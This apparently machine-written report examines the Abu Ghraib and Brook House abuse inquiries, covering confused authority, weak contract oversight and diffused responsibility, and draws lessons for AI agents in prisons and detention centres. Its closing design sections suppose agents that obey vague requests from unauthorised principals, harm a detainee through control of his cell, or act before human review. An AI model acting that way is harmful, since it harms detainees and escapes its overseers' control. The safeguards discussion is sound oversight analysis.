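# Lessons from institutional abuse inquiries for AI agents with coercive powers

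## Coercive powers, abuse inquiries and the tasks an AI agent could be given

Coercive power is the authority to make a person comply against their will, by confinement, force, restraint, search, penalty or loss of benefits. States give it to police, prison and detention officers, psychiatric ward staff and officials who can stop a payment. When some of these people abuse it badly enough and the abuse becomes known, a government may set up a public inquiry to find out how it happened. Inquiries into prisons, detention centres and care institutions have repeatedly found the same three failures: nobody was sure who could order what, outside checks failed to detect the abuse, and no one person was answerable for it.

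Institutions of this kind now buy AI systems for parts of the same work. Eiger, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Before, During, and After Incarceration*, catalogued 122 products from 53 companies that had advertised at the largest American corrections trade show, and found that AI is a growing part of what such companies sell. An AI agent goes further than most software because it takes actions itself, over several steps, to complete a task, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. There is little direct evidence about agents in such jobs. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, knew of no criminal justice tool that claimed to be agentic, and advised against using one because it might obscure which human was responsible for a lasting harm. A review of research on AI in government, *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*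 (2026), found no studies of agentic systems. The record of what human staff do with coercive powers is much longer, so it is a sensible place to start, though how much of it applies to machines is an open question.

### Coercive power and custodial functions

Prisons are the clearest example of coercive power. Officers lock cells at night, search them, and may use force on a prisoner who refuses to leave one. Paperwork can also be a means of coercion. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that a prisoner's security classification in Michigan's prisons helps determine how freely that person can move, how closely staff supervise them and which activities they can join.

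An immigration removal centre holds people whom the government means to deport, and who may have committed no crime. Staff there can move a detainee into segregation or hold their arms on the way to an aircraft. On a locked ward, nurses can pin a patient down, shut them alone in a room or sedate them. These measures are called restrictive practices, meaning restraint, seclusion or sedation that staff use to control a person in care or custody. A benefits agency can coerce people by cutting off the money that pays their rent, adding a penalty, or deducting a supposed debt from their next payment, which a person without savings will find very hard to resist.

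A custodial function is a task in running a place that people cannot freely leave, such as locking, watching, classifying, segregating or medicating them. Custodial functions overlap with coercion, but counting heads at night forces nobody to do anything, and stopping a benefit is coercion without custody. The distinction matters when an operator (the public body or contractor that runs an institution, or deploys an AI system in it) describes a new system as a mere aid to routine. Even if that description is accurate, officers may still decide whom to search or segregate based on that routine work.

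### What a public inquiry can and cannot do

A public inquiry is an official investigation into a matter of public concern. It reports findings and recommendations but imposes no punishment. In the United Kingdom, the strongest kind is held under the Inquiries Act 2005, which lets a minister open an inquiry where events have caused, or could cause, public concern. Under section 21, the chair can require a person to give evidence in person or in writing, and to hand over documents or objects for examination. That person may object that they cannot comply or that the demand is unreasonable. The chair rules on the objection and, when judging reasonableness, must weigh the public interest in getting the information.

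Chairs mostly keep this power in reserve. According to the Explanatory Notes to the Act, inquiries usually ask informally first, and people comply with the vast majority of such requests. Presumably they do so partly because they know they could be compelled. Inquiries outside the Act cannot compel anyone, but some still succeed. In *Public inquiries*, the law professor Williams (2026) gives the example of the panel on the Hillsborough football stadium disaster, which lacked statutory powers but uncovered long-suppressed facts about 97 deaths.

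Australian royal commissions have stronger powers. *From Fact Finding to Truth-Telling* (Tjandra, 2022) lists powers to summon witnesses, put them under oath, apply for search warrants, and issue an arrest warrant for a witness who ignores a summons. A witness before a federal commission also loses the usual right to refuse to give self-incriminating answers, but courts cannot admit those answers as evidence against the witness. This arrangement suits inquiries into institutional abuse because a guard who took part often knows the most about it and would have strong reason to stay silent in a criminal trial.

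No inquiry can convict anyone or award damages. A British inquiry panel has no power to rule on civil or criminal liability, and its findings "cannot and do not have legal effect", according to the official commentary on section 2. The panel may still state facts from which readers will infer fault. Its recommendations are not binding either. Williams cites a 2018 finding by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, that no organisation in government or Parliament was responsible for tracking whether departments carried out recommendations. A year after the inquiry into Brook House, an immigration removal centre at Gatwick Airport, its chair said that the government had implemented one of her 33 recommendations.

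### How far to trust the findings

The great strength of this evidence is its depth. An inquiry can compare rosters, emails, medical notes and camera footage with the testimony of the people who suffered the abuse and the people accused of it, and can question both groups about the same events. It also has time and money that few researchers have. According to figures Williams collects, British inquiries have taken about two and a half years on average, and their average cost in the decade after 2014 was £69.4 million. The result is still a judgment, and Williams suggests reading a final report as what the chair "believes" to be the facts. Williams also notes that some chairs separate what they are certain of from what they think probable and from disputes they could not settle.

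Hindsight distorts an inquiry's judgments about how managers handled complaints. A chair who knows that a ward became a scandal will read an old complaint as a warning, but the manager who received it in the same week as forty others, most of them about the food, did not know what would happen.

Selection is a bigger problem. Ministers alone decide which events get a statutory inquiry, and Williams finds no pattern in their choices. The government agreed to an inquiry into the Omagh bombing, for example, but refused a similar one into the 1974 Birmingham pub bombings. The Infected Blood Inquiry, which investigated the treatment of patients with contaminated blood products, criticised this arrangement because the minister may want to protect their own department. The record therefore consists of scandals that became public and that a minister agreed, willingly or not, to have investigated.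 It omits abuse that nobody discovered and abuse that an inspector stopped early, so a reader who knows only the inquiries will underrate inspection.

Inquiries also almost never have a comparison group. Suppose that 80 of a country's 100 locked wards have muddled lines of authority, and that abuse breaks out in ten wards purely by chance. About eight of those ten will have muddled authority. Anyone who investigates only the ten may well blame the muddle, even though it made no difference in this example. To learn whether muddled authority raises the risk of abuse, an investigator would have to compare the ten wards with the 90 where no abuse occurred.

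For these reasons, inquiries are good evidence about how abuse went on but poor evidence about how often it did. A single well-documented case can show that a safeguard is not enough. If beatings continued despite regular inspections, then regular inspections of that kind do not suffice, though the case cannot show how often they work elsewhere. Recommendations deserve more caution than findings because they are predictions about what would fix the problems an inquiry found in one place. According to Williams, nobody has systematically evaluated what inquiries achieve.

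### Three failures

*Ambiguous authority* means that it is unclear who may order, approve or forbid a coercive act. For example, a nurse might believe that only the duty doctor can order seclusion, while the doctor assumes that the nurse in charge decides. A patient could then spend the night locked alone in a room because the nurse and the doctor each think the other ordered it.

*Weak oversight* means checks that exist but lack the access, independence, information or power to find and stop abuse. For example, an inspector might visit a detention centre twice a year on dates the contractor knows, read incident forms filled in by officers, and never talk to a detainee without an officer in the room. The usual remedy is an independent monitor, a body outside the operator with the right to enter, see records and speak privately with the people inside.

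*Diffused responsibility* occurs when tasks are spread across so many people or systems that none of them acts on a wrong or answers for it. Suppose a benefits agency buys debt-calculating software from one firm and pays another to send the letters and answer the phone. A woman who owes nothing loses part of her income every fortnight, and everyone she calls truthfully tells her that they did not make the decision.

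Responsibility can be diffused even when authority is clear. In the benefits example, everyone may know which official is entitled to impose a debt, yet that official may never have looked at the case.

### The problem of many hands

The idea behind diffused responsibility comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who calls it the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) argued that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People commonly respond by blaming the person at the top, but Thompson (2014) observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that leaders who "take responsibility" seldom suffer much for it, and the search for anyone else responsible often stops there. Blaming only the organisation is no better, because it makes every member equally guilty or equally excused, whatever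 each of them did.

Thompson goes further in holding individuals responsible, and uses two tests. The first is whether the person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome. The second is whether they acted without compulsion and without excusable ignorance. Large organisations make it easy to find excuses under both tests. A common one is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true where staff are interchangeable. Thompson (2017) replies in *Designing Responsibility* that if this excuse clears one person, it clears each of the others too, which would mean that nobody caused the outcome. The causal test therefore needs an amendment. An act counts as a cause if, without any other sufficient act, the outcome would not have happened without it. An officer who holds down a detainee's legs is still a cause of the resulting injury, even if a colleague was ready to do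 the same.

Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it looks. A manager can be responsible without having foreseen the particular assault, if they should have known that assaults of that kind were likely. Describing the harm narrowly also makes it easier to identify who is responsible. It may be impossible to say who caused "the abuse at the centre", but someone was probably responsible for the fact that nobody read the use-of-force forms in May.

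The damage an organisation does can still exceed the sum of everyone's individual faults. Thompson therefore turns from blame for past failures to future design, and proposes naming particular people in advance to oversee the organisation's structure, with a duty to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, everyone knows whom to blame for the next failure. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, but Thompson concedes that the two conflict, because much of what overseers need to know comes from friends inside the organisation.

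Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deciding not to assign individual blame. The commission wrote that "information was not shared", and a reformer cannot tell from this whose job to redesign. Even an inquiry with no power to punish has good reason to record who did what.

AI agents add a new kind of participant to Thompson's problem of many hands. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the problem to systems in which several agents interact, and points out that even one agent's behaviour may combine a system prompt (standing instructions), a user's request, text the model generated, and material from other software. Different people may be responsible for each of these. Thompson's second test was designed for humans, and it is unclear what it would mean for a program to plead ignorance or compulsion. The people who built, bought, configured and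 supervised the system can still answer for it, but more people are involved than on the old ward.

### Five levels of AI function

What an AI system does to the people in an institution can be sorted into five levels.

| Level | Example task | Where the coercive power lies |
|---|---|---|
| Records and summarises | Condensing a patient's notes for the next shift | With staff, whom the system steers |
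| Watches and alerts | Flagging a prisoner's phone call for an officer to hear | With staff, whom the system steers |
| Recommends | Proposing a security level for a new prisoner | With staff, whom the system steers |
| Decides | Stopping a benefit payment with no official's approval | With the system |
| Acts physically | Locking a door to keep a detainee in a room | With the system |

AI can steer decisions at the lowest level, through the summaries and drafts that staff work from. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a set of interviews about AI in the British public sector, one participant described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and got back "something completely different". If she had not read it, the client might have received the wrong care plan. This is a single second-hand anecdote, but it is plausible that an error in a file would carry through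 to the decisions based on it. Eiger and colleagues raise a similar worry about police reports, where an AI-written first draft may anchor the officer who edits it.

The hardest boundary to maintain is the one between recommending and deciding. Operators usually rely on human review, which requires a person to check an AI system's output before it takes effect. If the reviewer approves everything in a few seconds, the system in practice holds the power that the law gives the reviewer. Sometimes outsiders cannot tell how decisions are divided between the system and people. Eiger and colleagues examined Aida, a chatbot that interviews people when they arrive in prison and whose maker markets it as a way to inform housing, supervision and parole decisions. They could not establish whether Aida makes such decisions automatically or what part a human plays.

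When an officer orders a robot to block a corridor, the officer decides whether to use coercion. The robot still controls some of how the order is carried out, such as how hard it pushes and when it stops, and to that extent it has coercive power of its own.

Engineers have graded automation for decades. The history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins with a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The closest predecessor of the five levels is the model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who divided what a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. More recent scales measure other things. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by the role left to the user, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch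 and press an emergency stop. They ask, but do not settle, how to keep an approver's consent from becoming meaningless.

That ranking is useful, but the user of a prison system is the officer, so the ranking leaves out the prisoner. Autonomy is also different from coercive power. An agent that summarises case files all night unsupervised is highly autonomous but has no coercive power, while a door lock can confine someone with almost no autonomy, because an officer controls it.

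An agent can also move up several levels in one task. It might read the night's incident notes, flag a fight, propose segregation for one of the men involved, and then reassign his cell in the prison's database. Each action therefore has its own level, and the product as a whole may not have one. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* warns that findings about accountability for chatbots, where a person can read each output before using it, do not transfer to agents that act across several systems without review at each step. An officer who checks only the agent's morning summary will learn about the segregation after the man has already spent the night there.

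## Abu Ghraib: unclear command over guards and interrogators

In the autumn of 2003, the US Army held 6,000 to 7,000 people at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad. It suspected some of attacking its troops and wanted to question them, while many others were there for ordinary crimes. Military police from one brigade guarded the detainees and military intelligence soldiers from another interrogated them, but the brigades' commanders never settled who was in charge of what. Between October and December, guards on one cellblock beat and sexually humiliated detainees, and photographed themselves doing it.

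### The abuse and its discovery

Major General Antonio Taguba's *Article 15-6 Investigation of the 800th Military Police Brigade* (2004) found that guards had punched and kicked detainees, kept them naked for days, piled them up and jumped on them, and forced them into sexual poses for photographs. They stood one man on a box with a sandbag over his head and wires attached to his body to simulate electric torture. Taguba also believed detainees who described beatings with a chair, threats of rape, and the sodomising of a man with a chemical light.

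Specialist Joseph Darby, a junior enlisted soldier in the guards' own company, exposed the abuse. He found the photographs on discs he got from Corporal Charles Graner, who was in charge of the cellblock, Tier 1A, at night, and gave them to army criminal investigators in January 2004. Outsiders had earlier chances to stop the abuse. Red Cross delegates visiting in October 2003 found detainees naked in bare cells and protested, but the abuse continued. Major General Donald Ryder led a team of detention experts that assessed American-run prisons in Iraq from 13 October to 6 November, when the worst of the abuse was happening. The team concluded that no military police unit was purposely using inappropriate practices.

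The public learned of the abuse when the television programme *60 Minutes II* broadcast some of the photographs that spring, as CBS News recounted in *Iraqi POW Abuse Report Excerpts*. Investigators had promised Darby anonymity, but Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, named him in a televised congressional hearing in May.

Three official reports from 2004 are the main evidence. Taguba covered the military police brigade, and Lieutenant General Anthony Jones and Major General George Fay covered the military intelligence brigade. The Department of Defense's *Special Defense Department Briefing on Results of Investigation of Military Intelligence Activities* (2004) describes this division of labour. A panel under James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, examined detention across the whole department.

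None of the three was as independent as a good public inquiry. Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, who commanded coalition forces in Iraq, asked for Taguba's investigation, although his own headquarters had issued some of the orders in question. Rumsfeld appointed the Schlesinger panel. Army rules require an investigating officer to be senior to anyone under investigation, so Taguba, a two-star general, could not investigate Sanchez, who had three stars. The army added Jones to Fay's investigation because Fay was also too junior to investigate Sanchez.

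### Two brigades in one prison

The guards belonged to a battalion of the 800th Military Police Brigade, under Brigadier General Janis Karpinski. The interrogators worked under Colonel Thomas Pappas, commander of the 205th Military Intelligence Brigade. Karpinski's brigade answered to two headquarters, one in Iraq and one in Kuwait.

On 19 November 2003 Sanchez's headquarters put Pappas in charge of the base and gave him "tactical control" of the military police there, for the security of detainees and the protection of the base. This limited power let Pappas, an intelligence officer, direct the guards on particular tasks, while Karpinski, their own commander, remained responsible for training and disciplining them. Taguba thought this unsound because guards and interrogators have different aims. An interrogator may want a prisoner to be frightened, for example, while a guard needs the prison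 to be calm.

Taguba found little sign that either brigade recognised the order, and no evidence that Pappas had explained it to Karpinski or to the guards' battalion. Both commanders carried on as if the military police were still responsible for the detainees. When Taguba interviewed Karpinski, however, she blamed the problems on Pappas and one of his officers, saying that Pappas was in charge of the base.

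The order came too late to explain the worst abuse, and at most it worsened existing confusion. Nearly every witness placed the serious crimes in late October and early November, and the U.S. Army's court-martial record for Staff Sergeant Ivan Frederick, a senior guard on the night shift, dates his offences to about 8 November.

Around the end of October, Karpinski sent the guards' battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Phillabaum, to Kuwait for about two weeks, apparently to give him a rest from the pressure. She had the commander of another battalion run both. Taguba could find no written order for either move, and no indication that anyone had told the soldiers. A guard who checked the written orders during those weeks, at roughly the time of the worst abuse, would have found the wrong commander named.

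### Interrogation rules that kept changing

The army's field manual at the time listed 17 approaches to questioning and prohibited force. In December 2002 Rumsfeld approved harsher techniques for the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay. He withdrew most of them six weeks later and issued a narrower list in April 2003. Interrogators in Afghanistan had meanwhile been stripping prisoners, putting them in stress positions, depriving them of sleep and exploiting their fear of dogs.

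Interrogators who had used these methods elsewhere brought them to Iraq, and units also spread them by sharing written lists. On 14 September 2003 Sanchez approved a dozen techniques beyond those in the field manual. His superiors at Central Command objected that the policy was too aggressive, and on 12 October he replaced it with a narrower one. Fay found that the policy had changed three times in less than thirty days, and that interrogators were confused about what they could do and who had to approve it.

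The Schlesinger panel wrote that techniques meant for Guantánamo were "neither limited nor safeguarded" once they reached Afghanistan and Iraq. The legal position also differed because the US government accepted that the Geneva Conventions applied in Iraq. Taguba objected on practical grounds that many of the people at Abu Ghraib were Iraqi criminals with no known link to international terrorism, so there was much less reason to expect valuable intelligence from them.

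Even Pappas, the senior officer on the base, got the rules wrong. He approved the use of dogs in interrogations, mistakenly believing that Sanchez had delegated this power to him.

### How "setting the conditions" became abuse

Major General Geoffrey Miller, the commander at Guantánamo, led a team to Iraq in late August 2003 to advise on getting more intelligence from detainees. The team said that detention should be humane, but also that guards should be "actively engaged in setting the conditions for successful exploitation". Army regulations kept military police out of interrogations. Two months later, Ryder's team recommended clearly separating the work of guards and interrogators. Sanchez therefore had opposite advice from two expert teams about the guards' role.

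According to Taguba, nobody formally gave Karpinski's brigade the task that Miller had proposed. Instead, interrogators from military intelligence and other agencies asked the guards to do it. Sergeant Javal Davis, one of the suspects, recalled remarks to Graner and Frederick such as "Loosen this guy up for us" and "Make sure he has a bad night." Specialist Sabrina Harman, asked about the man on the box, said that her job was to keep detainees awake.

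A request for "a bad night" specified a result and left the method to the guard. These guards had no training in running a prison, and few had access to a copy of the Geneva Conventions. Other soldiers told Davis that Tier 1A had its own rules, but he never saw them written down. Graner complained to him that the interrogators never put their requests in writing. Davis also understood that intelligence staff were praising Graner because detainees were "breaking down real fast"; they either did not ask how he had done it or already knew.

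Fay also saw that the abuse escalated gradually. Interrogators used clothing as an incentive, taking it away from detainees who would not cooperate. Fay concluded that the nudity probably helped to dehumanise the detainees and prepared the way for worse abuse.

Davis's explanation for not reporting any of this is a clear example of diffused responsibility. He said he had assumed that someone would have spoken up if the guards were breaking the rules, and that the wing belonged to military intelligence, which seemed to approve.

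Davis and Harman's testimony is less reliable because they were suspects and it suited them to say that they had acted on request. Taguba accepted the general picture, partly because of the abuse itself and partly because people who were not suspects gave similar accounts. Specialist Jason Kennel, for example, said that intelligence staff told guards to take away detainees' mattresses, sheets and clothes. But Taguba found no direct evidence that guards took part in interrogations, and the Schlesinger panel pointed out that the abuse in the photographs was not part of any authorised interrogation and did not target people with intelligence value. Vague requests may have taught the guards that cruelty was acceptable on Tier 1A, but abuse such as the human pyramid could happen without anyone requesting it.

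Other soldiers refused. Kennel said that if intelligence staff wanted him to strip cells "they needed to give me paperwork", and someone later told him that guards were not allowed to do anything to embarrass the prisoners. William Kimbro, a navy dog handler, would not take part in improper interrogations despite considerable pressure. Taguba's explanation is that Kimbro "knew his duties", unlike most of the guards on Tier 1A.

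### Contractors outside the chain of command

The army was short of interrogators and hired some from CACI, a Virginia company. Another company, Titan, supplied interpreters. Unlike the contractor that ran Brook House, the British removal centre, CACI did not run the prison, but its staff worked beside soldiers and made requests of them. Fay found that the army had hired CACI's interrogators through an Interior Department purchasing agreement meant for information technology, and that about 35 per cent of them had no formal military training in interrogation.

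A contractor had no authority to command soldiers, and at the time the army could not realistically court-martial a contractor. Taguba nevertheless concluded that one CACI interrogator had allowed or instructed guards to "set conditions", and clearly knew that this amounted to physical abuse. Such a finding could lead to a military trial for a soldier, but Taguba recommended that the interrogator be reprimanded, dismissed and stripped of his security clearance. Taguba's report is also inconsistent about who employed whom, listing one interpreter as a Titan employee in one place and a CACI employee in another. It recommends a recognisable uniform for contractors so that people could tell them apart from the detainees.

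Former detainees sued CACI in 2008. Three of them, whom Common Dreams describes as a school principal, a fruit vendor and a journalist, eventually took their case to a jury. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represented them, theirs was the only lawsuit by Abu Ghraib torture victims to reach one (*Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors*, 2026). CACI argued that the army, not the company, had controlled its interrogators. It also brought a claim against the US government to make it cover any damages. The first trial, in spring 2024, ended without a verdict. That November, a second jury found CACI liable for conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu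 Ghraib Case*).

The verdict was upheld on appeal in March 2026, by two votes to one. The men had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in American federal courts. In June the Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new rights to sue under that statute for violations of international norms. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) describes how the plaintiffs then tried to save their case by likening CACI to pirates, since piracy is one of the few wrongs the statute may still cover. On 28 August the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), reversed the judgment and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case.

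The judges decided only that the statute gives no right to sue over what CACI's interrogators had done. They did not reconsider the conduct itself. The three men have lost their award after 18 years of litigation, but the dismissal is "without prejudice", so it does not itself bar a new claim on another legal basis.

### Who was punished

Taguba recommended discipline for senior officers, including removing Karpinski and Phillabaum from command and reprimanding Pappas. Only enlisted soldiers were sentenced to prison. Courts martial convicted eleven of them, none above staff sergeant.

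| Person | Rank and role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ricardo Sanchez | Lieutenant general, commander in Iraq | Cleared by the army's inspector general |
| Janis Karpinski | Brigadier general, military police brigade | Removed from command, demoted to colonel |
| Thomas Pappas | Colonel, military intelligence brigade | Removed from command, reprimanded, fined $8,000 |
| Steven Jordan | Lieutenant colonel, interrogation centre | Acquitted of mistreating detainees; conviction for disobeying an order later thrown out |
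| Ivan Frederick | Staff sergeant, guard | Eight years in prison |
| Charles Graner | Corporal, guard | Ten years in prison |
| Lynndie England | Private first class | Three years in prison |

In *Alleged Improprieties by BG Janis Karpinski*, the Army Inspector General substantiated an allegation of dereliction of duty against Karpinski, but not Taguba's accusations that she had misled his team and disobeyed an order.

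Jordan's authority at the interrogation centre was ambiguous. Taguba called him its former director and accused him of misrepresenting his leadership role, while Jordan maintained that he had been only a liaison officer. A court can hardly convict an officer of failing to supervise people without proof that he was supposed to supervise them.

### A few individuals or a system?

President George W. Bush blamed the scandal on "a few American troops". Critics answered that the abuse resulted from decisions made much higher up. Each of the three reports contains evidence for both accounts.

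Taguba's psychiatric adviser attributed the abuse to the "wanton acts of select soldiers in an unsupervised and dangerous setting", blaming both individual soldiers and the conditions they worked in. Taguba emphasized leadership. Four soldiers from the same battalion had beaten detainees at another camp, Camp Bucca, in May 2003, and he found no evidence that Karpinski or Phillabaum had retrained anyone afterwards. Karpinski suggested that lenient treatment of those four had encouraged the guards at Abu Ghraib. Taguba rejected this because the Bucca cases were not finally settled until late December, after the abuse.

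Fay named misconduct by a small group of "morally corrupt" soldiers and civilians among the main causes, but his incident counts suggest that the group was not so small. He found that intelligence personnel had requested, encouraged or condoned abuse by the guards in 16 of the 44 alleged incidents he examined, and had taken part directly in 11. The Schlesinger panel, whose appendix on psychology drew on the Stanford prison experiment, found no official policy of abuse but did find "institutional and personal responsibility at higher levels".

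Jones came closest to settling the dispute, by separating two kinds of abuse. Soldiers who violently or sexually assaulted detainees must have known this was wrong under any version of the rules. Others committed abuse, such as keeping a man naked, because they misunderstood the rules or thought someone had approved it. Jones thought Sanchez's policy memoranda had indirectly led to some of the second kind.

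Taguba's report also includes a partial comparison group, which inquiries usually lack. Two other battalions in Karpinski's brigade ran their detention sites well, one of them with little or no guidance from her headquarters, so poor brigade leadership was not enough to produce abuse. But that battalion held about 100 detainees, while a single battalion at Abu Ghraib held thousands, and the Schlesinger panel put the ratio there at about 75 detainees per guard at one point. Understaffing could explain the difference between the sites as well as unclear command could. The systemic account does not explain well why Graner enjoyed the abuse, but it is still the stronger explanation of why nobody stopped it for weeks.

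### Instructions from several principals

An AI agent in a prison would probably also have several principals, meaning people or bodies whose instructions it should follow. The governor's office might configure it, a contractor might send it tasks, and a night officer might type requests into it. At Abu Ghraib, the damaging requests came from interrogators who had no clear authority over the guards. An agent would therefore need a list of which role may order each coercive act, and should treat requests from anyone else as information rather than instructions. Pappas's mistake about the dogs shows that a principal can sincerely claim a power that nobody delegated to them, so the agent should also check such claims against a record that the principal cannot edit.

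Vague requests are harder to deal with. "Have him ready to talk by morning" contains nothing forbidden, but an agent that controls a cell's lights, meal schedule and exercise times could make a man's night miserable without exceeding any single permission. The safest rule is that a request for a result never authorises coercion to achieve it. Kennel applied much the same rule when he asked for paperwork.

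An agent's permissions should also apply only in the places for which someone approved them. An operator that copies an agent's settings from a high-security prison to an immigration centre repeats what happened when the Guantánamo techniques spread to Iraq. An agent that misses an update in October will also keep following September's rules.

When its principals disagree, or nobody knows who is in command, the agent should choose the less coercive option and refer the matter to a named person. This rule needs an exception for immediate danger, because if two cellmates are fighting, waiting for an answer could get one of them killed. The agent should alert a human as soon as it uses the exception.

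Graner complained that he got nothing in writing, but an AI agent can record every request with its sender and time. Such a record would have let Taguba rely much less on the recollections of suspects. It would have helped the detainees during the abuse only if someone outside both brigades had been reading it.

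## Brook House: safeguards that existed on paper in a contractor-run detention centre

Brook House, the immigration removal centre beside Gatwick Airport, had a detailed contract, written rules for using force and segregating detainees, and several bodies to check that staff followed them, whereas at Abu Ghraib the army never settled who commanded the guards. G4S, a security company, ran the centre from 2009 to 2020 for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The building had the design of a fairly high-security prison and lacked the facilities to hold anyone for more than a few days, but most people stayed much longer, and the law set no limit on how long they could be held.

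On 4 September 2017 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast footage that Callum Tulley, a G4S detention officer, had secretly filmed at Brook House between March and July. It showed officers insulting detained people and using force on some who were ill. Two of the detained men went to court to get an investigation that could compel witnesses, and won in 2019 (Eves, 2023, *The Brook House Inquiry Report Volume III*). That November the home secretary set up a statutory inquiry, chaired by Kate Eves.

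*The Brook House Inquiry Report Volume I* (Eves, 2023) found 19 incidents with credible evidence of treatment that could breach the European ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The inquiry covered only five months, from April to August 2017, and 19 is probably an undercount even for that period. The incidents run from 28 March to 6 July, which is roughly when Tulley was filming, and none dates from the last eight weeks of the period. That gap more likely reflects a lack of evidence than an end to the abuse.

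### One evening in April

The man the inquiry calls D1527 was an Egyptian asylum seeker who said he had been tortured in Egypt. On 25 April 2017 he was on E Wing, where G4S put vulnerable people, and an officer was supposed to be watching him constantly. At about 7pm the duty manager found him curled around the toilet with a ripped T-shirt tied around his neck, and cut it off. D1527 then put a phone battery in his mouth. Staff called him "a child" and worse, probably within his hearing. The manager complained about having to write a use-of-force report, but he wrote one.

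Some time after half past eight, Tulley heard D1527 choking. D1527 was trying to strangle himself with his hands. Tulley called for help, and three officers took hold of D1527's arms and legs. A fourth, Yan Paschali, knelt with D1527's head between his knees and put his hands around D1527's neck. When D1527 screamed, Paschali pressed on his throat and quietly told him he was going to put him "to fucking sleep". Paschali let go about 14 seconds later, after Tulley said "Yan, Yan, easy". A nurse, Joanne Buss, was in the cell throughout. The staff eventually left D1527 lying on the floor, and Tulley went to a staff toilet and cried.

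None of the officers filed a use-of-force report. Paschali had told Tulley "no use of force, as it stands", which Tulley took as an instruction. A colleague filled in the medical form for Buss, writing that D1527 had tried to strangle himself and adding: "Hands removed from his neck. Slight redness noted on his neck." A manager reading this would have assumed the hands were D1527's own.

Paschali told the inquiry he had been bracing D1527's neck to stop him swallowing the battery. Eves rejected this account. Paschali had not mentioned a battery to anyone in the cell, he could not say when it had left D1527's mouth, and two weeks later Tulley filmed him describing how he had been "choking" the man. Buss said she had not seen the hold, but Eves thought she probably had. Eves judged that the treatment could amount to inhuman and degrading treatment but not to torture, because it was brief and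 caused no significant physical injury.

D1527 did not complain. Someone had told him that the man who attacked him was just doing his job, and he assumed detention was like this. None of the staff who had been in the cell reported the assault. Nine days later, D1527 was in distress again, shouting from the safety netting between the landings, and Tulley asked one of those officers how best to deal with someone like this. The officer laughed and said, "What Yan did."

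Without the hidden camera there would have been almost nothing to investigate. But covert filming is a poor safeguard, because it needs an employee willing to deceive colleagues for months and helps nobody until the footage is broadcast, which in this case was more than four months after the assault.

### What the contract measured

The Home Office decided whom to detain and remained ultimately responsible for detainees' welfare. G4S employed the officers, ran the wings and investigated less serious complaints against its own staff. Another part of G4S provided healthcare, and a different company took people to their flights.

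The Home Office paid G4S about £1 million a month for all this, minus deductions for failures on 30 performance measures. The amounts below come from the Brook House Inquiry's *The operation of Brook House*.

| Failure | Deduction at June 2017 rates |
|---|---|
| A person escapes from the centre | £30,000 |
| A person dies by self-harm and staff had not followed procedure | £10,000 |
| A person is injured by self-harm and staff had not followed procedure | £692 |
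| A serious complaint is upheld, such as assault or racial abuse | £519 |
| Any other complaint is upheld | £173 |
| Staff use force improperly | No specific deduction |

An escape therefore cost G4S three times as much as a death that staff might have prevented. The assault on D1527 cost the company nothing because he did not complain. If he had complained and an investigator had believed him, it would have cost about £500.

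The Home Office also relied on G4S to report its own failures, and rarely checked. People at Brook House harmed themselves 60 times during the five months, according to the Brook House Inquiry's *The Home Office contract performance management*, and G4S incurred no penalty. The Home Office explained that a penalty applied only if staff had broken procedure, but nobody in its monitoring team checked whether they had. In July 2017 a manager found a man unconscious in his cell and took about two minutes to check for a ligature, which he should have done at once. Nobody reported this as a failure, and witnesses at the inquiry disagreed about whether it should have counted as one.

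The Home Office measured staffing by adding up officers' hours over a whole day, which gave it no control over whether anyone was on a particular wing at a particular time. One manager said that every couple of months he had been the only manager covering four wings. G4S was fined a total of £2,205.75 for understaffing over the five months.

Deductions of every kind from the contractor's fees came to £32,154, well under 1 per cent of those fees for the period. By comparison, one former detainee later won £200,000 for inhuman and degrading treatment at Brook House, the East Anglian Daily Times reported.

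The National Audit Office's *The Home Office's management of its contract with G4S* (2019) concluded that G4S had "broadly delivered to the terms of the contract". This is damning because the terms required so little reporting. After the broadcast, the Home Office and G4S counted 84 separate incidents in the programme and agreed that the contract had required G4S to report four of them.

Philip Riley, the Home Office director responsible for detention, told the inquiry that he did not think the abuse would have happened if his department had properly resourced its management of the contract. That seems optimistic, because although more staff would have caught more missed shifts and late forms, an auditor who works from forms will not find an assault that nobody recorded. Eves's first recommendation, in the Brook House Inquiry's *The contract to run Brook House*, was that the Home Office verify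 what its contractor reports and penalise inadequate reporting, which would help provided that somebody checks more than the paperwork.

### Medical reports that doctors did not write

Rule 35 of the Detention Centre Rules 2001 is meant to get people out of detention when it is harming them. A doctor must report to the centre's manager if detention is likely to damage someone's health, if the doctor suspects that the person is suicidal, or if the person may be a victim of torture. The manager must send the report to the Home Office, which must then review the detention and consider release.

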